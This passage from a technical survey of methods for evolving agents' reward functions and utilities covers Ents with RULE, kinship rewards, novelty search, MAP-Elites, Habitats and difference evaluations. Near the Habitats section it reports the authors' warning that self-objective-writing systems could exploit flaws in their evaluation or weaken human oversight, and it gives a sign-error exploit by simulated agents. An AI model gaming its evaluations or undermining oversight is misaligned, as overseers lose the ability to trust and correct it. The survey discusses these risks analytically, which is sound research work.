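If the offspring later collects the same number of coins by the same age, its lower weight makes them worth 0.0032 × 0.2886/0.3000 = 0.00308. This is more than the new expectation, so the next generation's weight goes back up to 0.3000. In a family whose habits stay the same, the weight therefore stays near 0.30. It would need about 23 more downward steps than upward ones to fall to 0.04.

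Unlike the earlier methods that use mutation, RULE makes no random changes to the weights. Offspring inherit values that their mother learned from experience, much as the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed animals inherit traits their parents acquired. Selection still plays a part, because an Ent that dies before giving birth passes on no values.

All Ents also share a single policy, which keeps learning from everyone's rewards. An Ent doesn't observe its own weights, so one with a high coin weight apparently behaves like its neighbours. Selection therefore has to work through differences in what happens to Ents rather than in what they pursue. Ents that collect fewer coins, perhaps by chance, tend to have more offspring and pass on lower coin weights, and the shared policy gradually learns to leave coins alone. Bailey likens this to a majority vote.

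### A population with too many coins

Coins don't benefit an Ent, and collecting them takes time away from eating and mating. In the first experiment, Bailey switched off learning and dropped a fixed number of coins into the world every 10 seconds, with ten runs at each of ten rates. Up to 30 coins per cycle had no effect on the population's chance of survival. At 50 or more, the population always died out.

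In the second experiment, the supply rose steadily from 10 coins per cycle. After 10,000 seconds it reached 107 in the slower version and 150 in the faster one. Bailey switched learning, RULE and evolution on or off. "Evolution" here means random mutation of genes for the body, such as size and lifespan, and leaves the reward weights alone. These are the numbers of populations that survived, with the average time to collapse where none did:

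| Condition | Slower increase | Faster increase |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 0 of 10 (6,192 s) | 0 of 10 (5,020 s) |
| Evolution only | 0 of 10 (4,940 s) | 0 of 10 (3,920 s) |
| Learning with fixed rewards | 0 of 10 (9,970 s) | 0 of 10 (7,925 s) |
| Learning and evolution | 0 of 10 (8,930 s) | 0 of 10 (5,940 s) |
| Learning and RULE | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Learning, RULE and evolution | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 (7,340 s) |

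Learning with fixed rewards delayed the collapse but never prevented it. With RULE and no evolution, most populations survived, and the average coin weight fell from 0.3 to 0.03 or 0.04. Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer gave up food or mates to get them.

Ents could have survived with fixed rewards. According to Bailey, Ents that collected fewer coins could have earned more under the original reward by living longer, eating more and having more offspring. The population died before the learner found this strategy. Bailey also made the problem harder than necessary by choosing a starting weight for coins that would make Ents chase them. A designer who knew that coins were useless would have set the weight to zero. RULE's advantage is that it corrected a bad weight without anyone having to identify which one was wrong.

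With evolution added, three quarters of the populations survived the slower increase, and some grew very large. In a representative run, the population surged after about 14,000 seconds and ended up collecting nearly every coin without collapsing. The Ents had become smaller, with their average maximum mass down from 25 kilograms to 13.6, and their maximum lifespan had fallen from 200 seconds to 118. All 12 populations died during the faster increase. Bailey suggests that harmful combinations of genes reduced the population before selection could remove those combinations.

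The survival counts cover all the repeated runs. The detailed accounts of population surges and changes in bodies come from runs that Bailey chose as representative, so the timing and size of these surges and changes are less certain.

### Vitamins, poisons and an unfamiliar object

In the third experiment, coins directly affected an Ent's stored energy and its chance of becoming ready to reproduce. A strong "vitamin" added 10 units of energy and made the Ent five times as likely to become ready. A weak one added half a unit and raised that probability by a quarter. "Poisons" reduced both. RULE was on and evolution was off.

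All six populations survived with each vitamin, and the coin weight rose to its maximum of 1. In representative runs, the rise took about 4,000 seconds with strong vitamins and 8,000 with weak ones. The food weight fell from 0.3 to 0.13 with strong vitamins and to 0.04 with weak ones, as Ents came to live on vitamins instead of plants.

With a weak poison and the slower increase, 9 of 12 populations survived and the coin weight fell to about 0.01. With a strong poison and the faster increase, none of the 12 survived. Bailey attributes the extinctions to the speed of the increase, but the poison was also stronger in that condition, so we can't tell from the counts alone which mattered. Either way, RULE changes the weights only through births, and a population that is dying quickly has few births.

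In the fourth experiment, Bailey trained a new population that had never seen coins, with a coin weight of 0.001, and then introduced either useless coins or vitamins. Over 20,000 seconds, the weight for useless coins stayed near zero, while the weight for vitamins began to rise after one or two thousand seconds and reached 1 at about 15,000. By the end, Ents had spread across the area where vitamins fell but kept away from the area where coins fell. This result is the most interesting for anyone who hopes to evolve goals that nobody foresaw, but the evidence for it is the weakest because there was only one run for each object.

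The reward also included a term for coins from the start. RULE can increase the weight on a dormant term, but it can't add a new one. Bailey proposes giving agents a mechanism that recognises surprising new things and adds terms for them, but leaves open how to build it.

### What people still set by hand

Bailey found the starting weights for the seven chosen components by trial and error, looking for values that kept a population going. Before the experiments began, the Ents learned a policy under these weights, and the world restarted whenever they all died. A further run of 10,000 seconds supplied the starting expectations. Bailey also had to choose α and β carefully, because steps that were too large drove every weight to its minimum or maximum. The weights for food and offspring have to stay between 0 and 1, so no family of Ents could evolve to dislike either.

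The fixed pain term gives the other weights a constant scale. It also reflects much of the designer's intention. Bailey writes that the Ents adapt "without being explicitly encouraged to survive", but an Ent loses a full point for dying early and initially gains a full point for each offspring. The reward leaves out only the survival of the population as a whole. After the coin experiment, the weights for food and offspring averaged about 0.32 and 0.97, close to where they started, so RULE had repaired one part of a utility that a person had mostly written.

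### Deriving the reward from shared genes

If reproduction is what counts, a designer might skip the evolution of utilities and reward agents for spreading their genes. Abrantes and colleagues propose this. Their kinship score k is the fraction of genes that two agents have in common, and at each step a living agent's reward is

r = sum of k over all living agents, including itself

Take an agent with 32 genes. It has one child that shares 20 of them, and there is one stranger that shares 4. The agent's reward is 1 + 20/32 + 4/32 = 1.75 per step. If the child dies, the reward drops to 1.125. When the agent itself dies, it receives a final payment for the copies of its genes that live on:

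final reward = K₀ + γK₁ + γ²K₂ + …

Here K₀ is the agent's total kinship with the living at the moment of its death, K₁ is the total one step later, and so on. Without this reward, an agent would have no incentive to leave its family in a good position.

Abrantes and colleagues have written down what the optimal reward framework calls the fitness-based reward, for a world that has no score. Their reward counts the copies of a gene in the population. The argument is that evolution favours whatever increases this number, so an agent that learns to increase its reward learns to spread its genes, and the slow outer loop becomes unnecessary.

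But a discounted count of copies can favour extinction over lasting survival. With γ = 0.9, a dead agent whose family keeps 10 identical members for ten steps and then dies out gets a final reward of 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/(1 − 0.9), or about 65. If the family keeps 5 members forever, the final reward is only 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, so the agent would prefer extinction. A γ closer to 1 reverses this choice, but for any γ below 1, a large enough burst of descendants outweighs a smaller family that lasts. Abrantes and colleagues recognise that maximising the expected number of copies can also favour gambles that almost certainly end in extinction. They suggest rewarding the logarithm of the family's growth as a future improvement.

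The fitness-based reward may also be hard to learn from. If a family gathers food badly, its members take a while to starve, so the reward arrives long after the mistake. In some runs, Abrantes and colleagues used a faster signal, the food each agent collects multiplied by its kinship. They claim only that the gene-based reward points in the right direction, not that it is the best one for a given learner.

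The experiments took place on a 50 × 50 grid where agents gathered food, attacked one another and reproduced. In the main version, five founders each carried a different gene and had identical offspring. Agents trained with the gene-based reward formed larger populations and lived longer than agents whose policies came from CMA-ES, the evolutionary search that Metoyer used for rewards. When the two best families from each method shared a world, the CMA-ES families soon died out.

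This is good evidence that the reward works, but the comparison is narrow. CMA-ES evolved policies directly, without learning, and its designers didn't intend it for worlds where competitors keep changing. No population in the test evolved its own utilities, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the derived reward beats an evolved one. The genes served only to identify relatives, and they neither mutated nor encoded any behaviour. The method also works only in simulation, because the simulator has to read every agent's genes to calculate the reward.

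The agents' behaviour passed through four stages. They first attacked everyone they met. They then learned to reproduce, and as families grew, relatives increasingly killed one another. Next they learned to recognise and spare their kin. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them. When Abrantes and colleagues blocked attacks within one family, that family became smaller, so the cannibalism had helped the family's genes.

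### Evolving behaviour with no reward at all

Selection by survival doesn't require agents to have a utility function. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents, each with its own small neural network for choosing actions. The agents receive no reward and learn nothing during their lives. Those that gather enough water, energy and biomass to survive and reproduce pass copies of their networks to their children, with a little random noise added to every weight.

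On a map with sea on one side and land on the other, agents at first can't live away from the water. Some populations evolved the ability to travel inland, collect biomass and return, which Bejjani and colleagues call mining. They counted it as mining when the biomass lying on dry land fell by at least 10 per cent. They ran four populations for each combination of map size and senses, for up to two million steps:

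| Map | Starting population | With compass: mined | With compass: died out | No compass: mined | No compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

In another set of runs, agents that could see their surroundings moved less, ate more and formed larger populations than agents that couldn't. They attacked fairly rarely, but about 75 per cent of their attacks killed another agent. The effects of vision were more consistent on large maps.

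Behaviour that looks purposeful, such as an expedition for biomass, may come straight from an evolved policy, so it isn't evidence that agents have evolved a utility. An inherited utility should help most when an agent has to adjust to something within its own lifetime, which these agents can't do. But Bejjani and colleagues didn't compare them with agents that learn, so we don't know how much a utility would have added.

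Longer runs probably explain much of the contrast with the rebuilt Ackley–Littman world, where evolution alone came last. Agents with a compass began mining between 10,000 and 145,000 steps into a run, and the one population that mined without a compass took 275,000. The Ackley–Littman trials stopped at 2,000 steps. Population size also matters, because the search ends if the ecosystem dies out, whereas a search with an explicit score can always refill its population, however badly the agents do. Bailey started with 100 Ents, and some populations died out even with RULE, partly because the Ents had bad luck finding mates.

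### The world becomes the specification

Without a score, selection favours whatever helps agents survive and reproduce under the rules of the simulation, which people write and can get wrong. While building the Ents' world, Bailey accidentally reversed a sign in the formula for the energy used in movement. The Ents quickly learned to drive backwards in tight circles as fast as they could, which gave them energy without eating. This mistake in the world's rules had the same effect as a mistake in a reward.

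Rules that work as intended have side effects too. In the grid world of Abrantes and colleagues, an agent that kills another gets half of its stored food, and an old agent has no other way to hand food to its adult relatives. Self-sacrifice by the old depended on that rule, and cannibalism might never have been advantageous if agents could simply give food away. The shape of the land can matter as much as the rules. On an island, all four of Bejjani and colleagues' populations with a compass evolved mining, but around a lake only two did and the other two died out. The researchers suspect this is because walking due east or west from anywhere on the island leads back to water, whereas no such simple rule works around a lake.

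The designer therefore has to make choices about the world instead of the reward, and there may be more of them. Bailey's reward has seven weights. The Ents have more than 40 other settings, from digestion rate to field of hearing, and each plant has 16. Most of these don't need precise values, and a designer who wants to see what evolves can accept whatever results. But a designer who wants agents to do a particular task has to arrange the world so that they reproduce by doing it, which may be harder than writing a reward for the task. The effect of a rule is also harder to predict than the effect of a weight, because a rule influences the utilities only through learning, births and competition.

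Suppose the designer of the world with the burrow, meadow and thicket wants agents that avoid damage. Under the current rules, the thicket's short-lived families take over. If the designer prevents agents from reproducing before day 30, without editing their utilities or adding a score, those families leave no offspring and a preference for the meadow spreads instead. But this rule only works against damage that kills before day 30. A preference for a place that fed agents well and killed them on day 60 could still spread.

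## Evolving a collection of objectives for tasks not yet known

A designer who expects to need agents for several tasks, but doesn't yet know which tasks, can select for variety instead of survival or a task score. This produces a collection of different reward functions and the skills that agents learned from them. In the world with the burrow, meadow and thicket, the search for total food kept agents B and D, which behave identically, and discarded A and C. A search for variety would keep one agent for each place. If the designer later needed an agent that avoids damage, agent C would be available, although it ate the least.

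### Keeping many good solutions

Novelty search ignores the goal and selects whatever behaves differently from earlier candidates. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, score a candidate x by its average distance d from the k most similar behaviours, n₁ to n_k, in the current population and an archive of past discoveries:

novelty(x) = [d(x, n₁) + d(x, n₂) + … + d(x, n_k)] / k

Researchers evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. When they selected networks by how close the robot finished to the goal, dead ends trapped the search and only 3 of 40 runs solved the maze. Novelty search, which selects networks whose robots finish somewhere new, solved it in 39 of 40 runs. But after the researchers removed two of the maze's outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could finish somewhere new by wandering in a slightly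 different direction.

Quality-diversity methods keep the best candidate of each kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) presents MAP-Elites, a standard method of this type. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the range of each feature into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell that holds one candidate. The search repeatedly picks a stored candidate at random and mutates it. The child goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or if the child outperforms the candidate already there. Because candidates compete only within a cell, a short, fast robot cannot replace a tall, slow one.

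Somebody still has to decide which differences between objectives count. *AI-GAs* (2019) points out that differences between the weights of neural networks are often uninteresting, and that comparing behaviour works better. Reward functions can also differ in uninteresting ways. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to sort candidates into cells by the size of the reward program and the number of values the agent observes. "Food − damage" and "2 × food − 2 × damage" could land in different cells even though they reward the same behaviour.

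Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026), in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, use a language model to choose which differences between motions the search should preserve. They study tasks such as opening a drawer, where the designer knows the task but not which obstacles or extra requirements will come up. The model writes a test of success, three candidate fitness functions and several ways to describe a motion, each specifying what to measure and when. The search keeps a separate set of cells for each description. On four simulated tasks, this method outperformed a search that used expert-written measures and the same amount of computation. But the runs lasted only 50 generations, and Garrabé and colleagues expect the experts' measures to produce more variety in longer runs.

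### How Habitats works

Unlike Eureka, Habitats starts with no task, and unlike MAP-Elites, it needs no list of features. It compares rewards by how well the whole population's policies do on them. Each member of the population is a pair, made up of a reward program and the policy that learned from it. A generation has five steps:

1. **Training.** A new policy learns from each new reward. Policies from earlier generations stay as they are.
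2. **Cross-evaluation.** The system scores every policy on every reward. The scores form a table called the cross-fitness matrix, F, in which F[i, j] is the average total that policy i earns under reward j.
3. **Selection.** Pair i survives if policy i has the highest score on reward i and also beats a policy that acts at random.
4. **Planning.** A language model called the Planner reads the survivors, the matrix and two summary measures. It decides how many new rewards to create. For each one, it picks up to three parents, or none for a fresh start, and writes a short instruction.
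5. **Writing.** Another language model, the Mutator, turns each instruction into a reward program. It has four attempts to write one that runs. The survivors and the new pairs form the next generation.

Because training time is limited, the policy trained on a reward may not be the best at it, and a policy trained on a different reward may have learned the necessary skill more fully. Selection therefore removes rewards that agents can't learn in the time available and rewards whose skill another policy already has.

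Rewards can have very different scales, so the system rescales each column of the matrix to run from 0 to 1:

F̃[i, j] = (F[i, j] − lowest score in column j) / (highest score in column j − lowest score in column j)

The first summary measure, specialist quality, is the average scaled score of the N policies on their own rewards:

SQ = (F̃[1, 1] + F̃[2, 2] + … + F̃[N, N]) / N

The second, behavioural diversity, compares the policies' rows. If fᵢ is row i of the scaled matrix, then

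BD = average of [1 − (fᵢ · f_k) / (|fᵢ| |f_k|)] over all pairs of policies i and k

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two rows. It equals 1 when two policies do well on the same rewards in the same proportions, and 0 when they do well on entirely different rewards. The Planner's prompt calls for radical changes when quality is high and diversity is low, and for simpler rewards when the reverse is true.

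### A population of three

Suppose that three pairs produce these invented scores, with the scaled values in brackets:

| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 (1.00) | 2 (0.00) | 0 (0.00) |
| Policy 2 | 4 (0.33) | 8 (1.00) | 9 (1.00) |
| Policy 3 | 1 (0.00) | 3 (0.17) | 6 (0.67) |
| Random policy | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Policies 1 and 2 are each the best on their own reward and beat the random policy, so pairs 1 and 2 survive. On its own reward, policy 3 earns six times as much as the random policy, so it also learned something. But policy 2 earns 9 on that reward, more than policy 3 does, so pair 3 does not survive.

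Specialist quality is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.67)/3 = 0.89. The distance between rows is 0.77 for policies 1 and 2, 1.00 for policies 1 and 3, and 0.17 for policies 2 and 3, so behavioural diversity, their mean, is 0.65. Policies 2 and 3 are good at much the same things, so the population loses little variety when pair 3 dies.

Both measures are relative to the population, so they are hard to interpret when the population is small. Suppose a population has two pairs, and each policy scores 10.0 on its own reward and 9.9 on the other's. Rescaling turns each 10.0 into 1 and each 9.9 into 0, so quality and diversity both equal 1, even though the two policies may behave almost identically.

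### Variety in cards and in movement

Bolouri and colleagues tested Habitats in four simulated environments. In the Card Sandbox, an agent holds one card at a time and can draw it, discard it or place it in one of three slots on a table. The other three are Cart-Pole, a one-legged Hopper and a two-legged Cheetah. Two simpler methods used the same training and selection. In Direct Mutation, the language model rewrites each survivor's reward without a Planner. In Independent Generation, it writes new rewards without seeing any parents. These are the averages for the final populations over three random seeds:

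| Environment | Diversity: Habitats | Diversity: Direct Mutation | Diversity: Independent Generation | Quality: Habitats | Quality: Direct Mutation | Quality: Independent Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card Sandbox | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Cart-Pole | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Hopper | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Cheetah | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
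| Average | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Habitats had the highest diversity in every environment, and kept that lead when Bolouri and colleagues ran the searches for more generations and gave the moving agents at least 100 times as much training. Its lead in quality is much weaker, because it comes entirely from Cart-Pole, where results varied widely between seeds. In the other three environments, Direct Mutation's quality averaged 0.96 and Habitats' averaged 0.92.

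Bolouri and colleagues also counted the policies in each final population that clearly beat random behaviour and had distinct rows in the matrix. Habitats averaged 26 in the Card Sandbox, 7 for Cheetah, 3 for Hopper and 2 for Cart-Pole. Direct Mutation averaged 23, 4, 0 and 2 respectively. For Hopper, Direct Mutation had perfect specialist quality even though almost none of its policies had clearly learned anything. This is possible because quality only compares policies with one another. For the moving agents, Habitats' gains in diversity amounted to a few extra behaviours at most.

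Some of those behaviours differ strikingly. One policy makes the Cheetah gallop backwards, another makes it drag itself on its belly, and a third makes it jump on the spot. In the Card Sandbox, later rewards often built on earlier ones. A reward for three cards in ascending order led to one for ascending cards with equal gaps, and then to one for consecutive numbers.

### A generalist takes over

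Selection on the cross-fitness matrix can also reduce variety. In one Card Sandbox run, a policy learned from a reward called the Composite Arithmetic Solver, which combined multiplication with evenly spaced numbers. The policy did better than several specialists at their own games, including putting cards in order and making runs of consecutive numbers. Selection removed those specialists, as it did pair 3 in the example, leaving the population with a narrower set of behaviours.

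Over the following generations, the Planner and Mutator introduced rewards based on prime numbers, odd and even cards, divisibility and "sandwiches", in which two similar cards surround a different one, and the population became varied again. Bolouri and colleagues see this recovery as an example of the Planner's purpose. But the simpler methods also add new rewards in every generation, and Bolouri and colleagues don't compare how those methods recover from a takeover, so the Planner's contribution is uncertain. A second run had a similar takeover later on, and a third had none.

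When a generalist takes over from a specialist, the specialist's reward leaves the population along with its policy, so no score shows whether any remaining policy still has the skill. If another policy then beats the generalist on the generalist's own reward, the generalist is removed too, and the specialists' skills may disappear with it. MAP-Elites avoids this by keeping a candidate in every cell it has filled. Bolouri and colleagues suggest a permanent archive of behaviours as a future improvement.

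### Ten unseen card games

A varied collection is worth evolving only if it helps with later tasks. Baldassarre describes a two-phase way to measure this, in which a robot first learns freely and then has to solve tasks that a user sets. Bolouri and colleagues ran such a test in the Card Sandbox. Before evolution began, they chose ten games, such as playing cards in ascending order, collecting triplets, reaching a target sum and emptying the hand quickly. They drew 15 policies at random from each method's final survivors and froze them. For each game, a new learner then chose which of the 15 policies to follow at each step. It played against an agent trained from scratch on that game for 20,000 episodes.

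The win rate counts a tie as half a win, so 0.5 means that the two are level:

| Episodes of training on the new game | Habitats | Direct Mutation | Independent Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 20,000 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

After 5,000 episodes, Habitats and Direct Mutation were both nearly level with the agent that started from scratch. After 10,000, Habitats was ahead of both Direct Mutation and that agent, but its lead rests on few games. Five of the ten games ended in exact ties, with both sides scoring 10. Habitats won three games in every run (the target sum, high cards and sandwiches), and Direct Mutation won the same three.

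Most of the gap between Habitats and Direct Mutation comes from one game, where the goal is to empty the hand quickly. Judging from the published averages, the Habitats library narrowly beat the agent that started from scratch in two of three runs, while the Direct Mutation library lost all three. Yet Direct Mutation had the higher average score, 6.55 compared with 6.33. The test is therefore good evidence that a library of evolved skills can be reused, but only weak evidence that the Planner makes the library more useful.

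The prompts never mentioned the ten games, but several of the games closely resemble objectives that Habitats generated, including ascending order, triplets and sandwiches. Language models apparently generate ideas for card tasks similar to people's. A game of an unfamiliar kind would be a harder test. Bolouri and colleagues tested reuse only with cards, so we don't know whether a Cheetah that can crawl, jump and gallop backwards would learn a new movement faster.

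The comparison also leaves out the training needed to build the library. The final Habitats population had at least 26 policies on average, each trained for 20,000 episodes, for a total of at least 520,000. If the library saves 10,000 episodes on each new game, it has to help with at least 52 games to save as many episodes as it took to build. The true number is probably higher, because many policies did not survive to the final population and the agent trained from scratch may have mastered some games well before 20,000 episodes.

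The methods also differed in total computation. Every new policy got the same amount of training, but the Planner could set how many to create, while the simpler methods created one for each survivor. Drawing 15 policies from each method equalized the size of the libraries but not the computation used to evolve them.

### Where the taste comes from

The prompts in Habitats hint strongly at which behaviours to evolve, though they don't prescribe any. The Cheetah prompt lists running backwards as an example of an interesting objective, and Bolouri and colleagues feature the backward gallop most prominently. The card prompt suggests arranging cards in patterns and matching their values. The Mutator's prompt also calls for simple rewards with a clear purpose. Some results go beyond the examples. One Cart-Pole reward, for instance, has the agent cruise along the track with the pole hanging straight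 down, which is usually a failure.

The choice of language model matters even more. With everything else unchanged, final diversity in the Card Sandbox was 0.49 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.38 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 with Gemini 4 Argon. Specialist quality was nearly perfect with all three. The variety in a Habitats population therefore depends heavily on what the language model can generate, since selection works only on the model's output.

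Other systems explicitly use a language model's judgments of what is interesting. *OMNI* (2023) has a model predict which tasks people would find interesting, and combines its predictions with a measure of how fast the agent is learning each task. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) compares each new task with the most similar ones in its archive and discards the task if a model doesn't rate it as interestingly new. Such a filter addresses the problem seen in the maze without outer walls, where most of the novelty was trivial.

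The strongest evidence that this taste matches what people want comes from *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026). The system grows an archive of skills, each written as a reward program with a success condition and a list of prerequisites. If the agent is supposed to make a stone pickaxe but has no stone, for example, the program first rewards it for mining some. A language model proposes skills and judges whether they are correct, learnable and new. A skill enters the archive only if the agent's success rate on it rises by at least 5 percentage points during a trial period of training.

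Bornemann and colleagues tested the agent on 22 achievements that people had defined for Craftax-Classic, a survival and crafting game, after removing every mention of them from the language model's input. The agent succeeded 67 per cent of the time on average, while OMNI succeeded 39 per cent of the time. In a longer run in a larger version of the game, the archive grew to about 90 skills. When a language model combined these skills into plans, the agent scored 50.5 on four sets of difficult tasks, compared with 47.9 for an agent that had trained on the game's own rewards and then practised each set.

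However, the language model could read the game's source code, which reveals much about what its makers considered worth doing. Bornemann and colleagues acknowledge that when the model gets less information about an environment, performance depends heavily on what it learned in training. This approach should therefore work best in environments that resemble what people have written about.

### Selecting for later usefulness

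In Habitats, a pair can survive without being useful for anything. A reward for twitching one joint would survive if agents could learn to do it and no other policy did it equally well. The Mutator's prompt discourages pointless objectives, but selection doesn't remove them.

One alternative is to select for usefulness on sample tasks and hope that it carries over to new ones. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration*, did this with language-model agents that explore a website and write notes before anyone gives them a task. In training, the score for a set of notes K was

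R(K) = success rate with the notes − success rate without them

The sample tasks were 600 questions about 20 websites. After training, the agents explored new sites without any reward. On one benchmark, the notes raised the success rate of an agent based on the language model Qwen3-30B from 22 to 41 per cent. When the same model explored without this training, its notes slightly lowered the success rate, to 19.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues trained a way of exploring instead of evolving reward functions, so the comparison with Habitats is loose. But their result suggests that free exploration doesn't reliably produce useful knowledge unless the way of exploring has been selected for usefulness. Their method also requires sample tasks that resemble the later ones.

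Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They tested four simulated environments with three seeds each, and compared language models only in the Card Sandbox. They note that diversity scores aren't strictly comparable between methods, because each method measures its policies against its own rewards. They also note that selection may discard a good pair that narrowly loses by chance. As populations grow, the Planner may also have too much to read. They don't claim unbounded evolution, since the environments and the number of generations were limited.

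They also warn that outside controlled simulations, a system that writes its own objectives could produce unintended goals, exploit flaws in its evaluation or weaken human oversight. For any real-world use, they call for sandboxing, restricted permissions, independent evaluation, human approval before deployment, and reliable ways to stop the system and undo its actions. The Habitats loop has none of the human checks they list. It tests whether a reward program runs and whether a policy can learn from it, but not whether anyone would want an agent to pursue that reward.

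## Giving each agent in a group its own utility

Each agent in a group needs its own score, called an individual utility, and the two obvious choices both have problems. Suppose 30 rovers explore a planet, and the designer wants them to collect as much information as possible in total. If every rover receives the group's total, a rover that did something useful still gets a low score whenever the other 29 did badly. If each rover's score counts only what it observes itself, the rovers crowd around the same valuable sites.

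In *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Evolving Coordination*, Agogino and Tumer evolve a separate controller for each simulated rover rather than evolving the whole group as one candidate. Each controller is a neural network with 100 weights, so a candidate for a group of 30 rovers would have 3,000, which they consider too large a space to search. Good controllers would also disappear whenever their group did badly. Evolving the controllers separately requires choosing a score to select each one by.

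### Alignment and sensitivity

Agogino and Tumer want each agent's utility to be aligned with the group's score, so that an agent that improves its own utility also improves the group's score. They also want the utility to be sensitive to the agent's own actions and insensitive to those of other agents.

Let z be the state of the whole system, G(z) the group's score and gᵢ(z) the utility of agent i. The degree of alignment is

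```
       ∫∫ u[ (gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′)) × (G(z) − G(z′)) ] dz′ dz
F  =  ──────────────────────────────────────────────────
                         ∫∫ dz′ dz
```

Here z′ differs from z only in the state of agent i, and u[x] is 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise. F is therefore the proportion of agent i's possible changes that move both scores in the same direction.

The sensitivity at z is

```
            | gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z with agent i's part taken from z′) |
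λ  =  E    ─────────────────────────────────────────────────────
       z′   | gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′ with agent i's part taken from z) |
```

In this formula, z′ can be any other state of the system. The top line measures how much the utility changes when only agent i changes, and the bottom line measures how much it changes when everything except agent i changes.

The group's score is perfectly aligned with itself, but its sensitivity is low in a large group. If 30 rovers each move the total up or down independently by about the same amount, the other 29 together typically move it about 5.4 (√29) times as much as one rover does. A selfish score has infinite sensitivity because other agents can't affect it, but an agent can often raise it without helping the group.

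### Subtracting the group's score without the agent

The difference evaluation combines the two properties. It is the group's score minus what that score would have been without the agent:

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ + cᵢ)

The term z₋ᵢ is everything that agent i doesn't affect, and cᵢ is a fixed replacement for the rest. The replacement can stand for the agent's absence or for some default behaviour. Suppose agent i now acts differently, which changes the state from z to z′. The change in its difference evaluation is

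Dᵢ(z) − Dᵢ(z′) = [G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ + cᵢ)] − [G(z′) − G(z₋ᵢ + cᵢ)] = G(z) − G(z′)

Because the subtracted term doesn't depend on agent i, any change by that agent shifts D and G by the same amount, whatever replacement the designer picks.

The subtraction improves sensitivity more in some tasks than in others. If the group's score is a sum of separate contributions, the other agents' contributions cancel completely. If agent i affects everything, nothing cancels, and D is no better than G.

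The following example uses invented numbers. Three rovers can observe a crater worth 10 points and a ridge worth 6. A close observation records a site's full value and a distant one records half. The group's score counts only the best observation of each site. In three trials, rover C tries three different actions while its teammates are also still experimenting:

| Rover A | Rover B | Rover C | Group's score | C's selfish score | C's difference evaluation |
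|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crater, close | Ridge, close | Stays put | 16 | 0 | 16 − 16 = 0 |
| Crater, close | Stays put | Crater, close | 10 | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Crater, distant | Stays put | Ridge, close | 11 | 6 | 11 − 5 = 6 |

The group's score was highest when C stayed put, but only because A and B happened to do well in that trial. The selfish score was highest when C visited the crater, which A was already observing. Only the difference evaluation was highest when C visited the ridge, which was its only action that added anything.

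The second trial shows both properties. If C had gone to the ridge instead of the crater, the group's score and C's difference evaluation would both have risen by 6, while C's selfish score would have fallen by 4. If B had gone to the ridge, the group's score would again have risen by 6, but C's difference evaluation would have stayed at 0 because C had done nothing to raise it.

### Rovers in a changing world

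Agogino and Tumer compared the three scores in a square world 75 units wide, usually with 30 rovers and 30 sites. An observation is worth the site's value divided by the squared distance to the rover, and only the closest rover's observation of each site counts for the group. A rover's difference evaluation is therefore a sum over the sites where it is the closest rover. Each of those sites adds the value of its own observation minus the value of the second-closest rover's, and other sites add nothing.

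Each rover has its own pool of 10 neural networks, which turn readings about nearby sites and rovers into movements. Every 15 steps, it picks the best network in its pool nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise. It mutates that network, drives with it for 15 steps, scores it, puts it back in the pool and deletes the worst network. In the hardest version, the world never resets during 3,000 steps, but old sites vanish and new ones appear. Most results are averages over 100 runs.

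Rovers with the difference evaluation collected the most information and were still improving late in the runs. Rovers with the group's score improved slowly. Rovers with the selfish score improved at first and then got worse, as selection made them better at competing for the same sites. The differences grew with group size, which Agogino and Tumer varied from 5 to 70 rovers. With only five rovers in this version, the selfish score did as well as the group's score because the rovers rarely got in each other's way.

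The difference evaluation also worked well when rovers had less information. When rovers could detect others only within 4 units, those using the difference evaluation did almost as well as before, while those using the group's score did much worse. The group's score beat the selfish one only when the detection range was more than 20 units. Even with sensor noise at 80 per cent of the signal, the difference evaluation still did much better than the others.

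Agogino and Tumer's conclusion describes the headline figure of up to 400 per cent as an improvement over rovers that move at random, so the percentage refers to gains over that baseline rather than to totals. In the main 30-rover test, all the totals lie between about 800 and 1,300. Their earlier paper, *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems*, reports gains of up to 600 per cent, but its 30-rover totals are similarly close together.

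In these experiments, evolution changes the agents' controllers but not their utilities. The designer computes the difference evaluation with a formula that requires the group's score. The designer therefore doesn't have to create a separate score for each agent, but still has to decide what the group should achieve.

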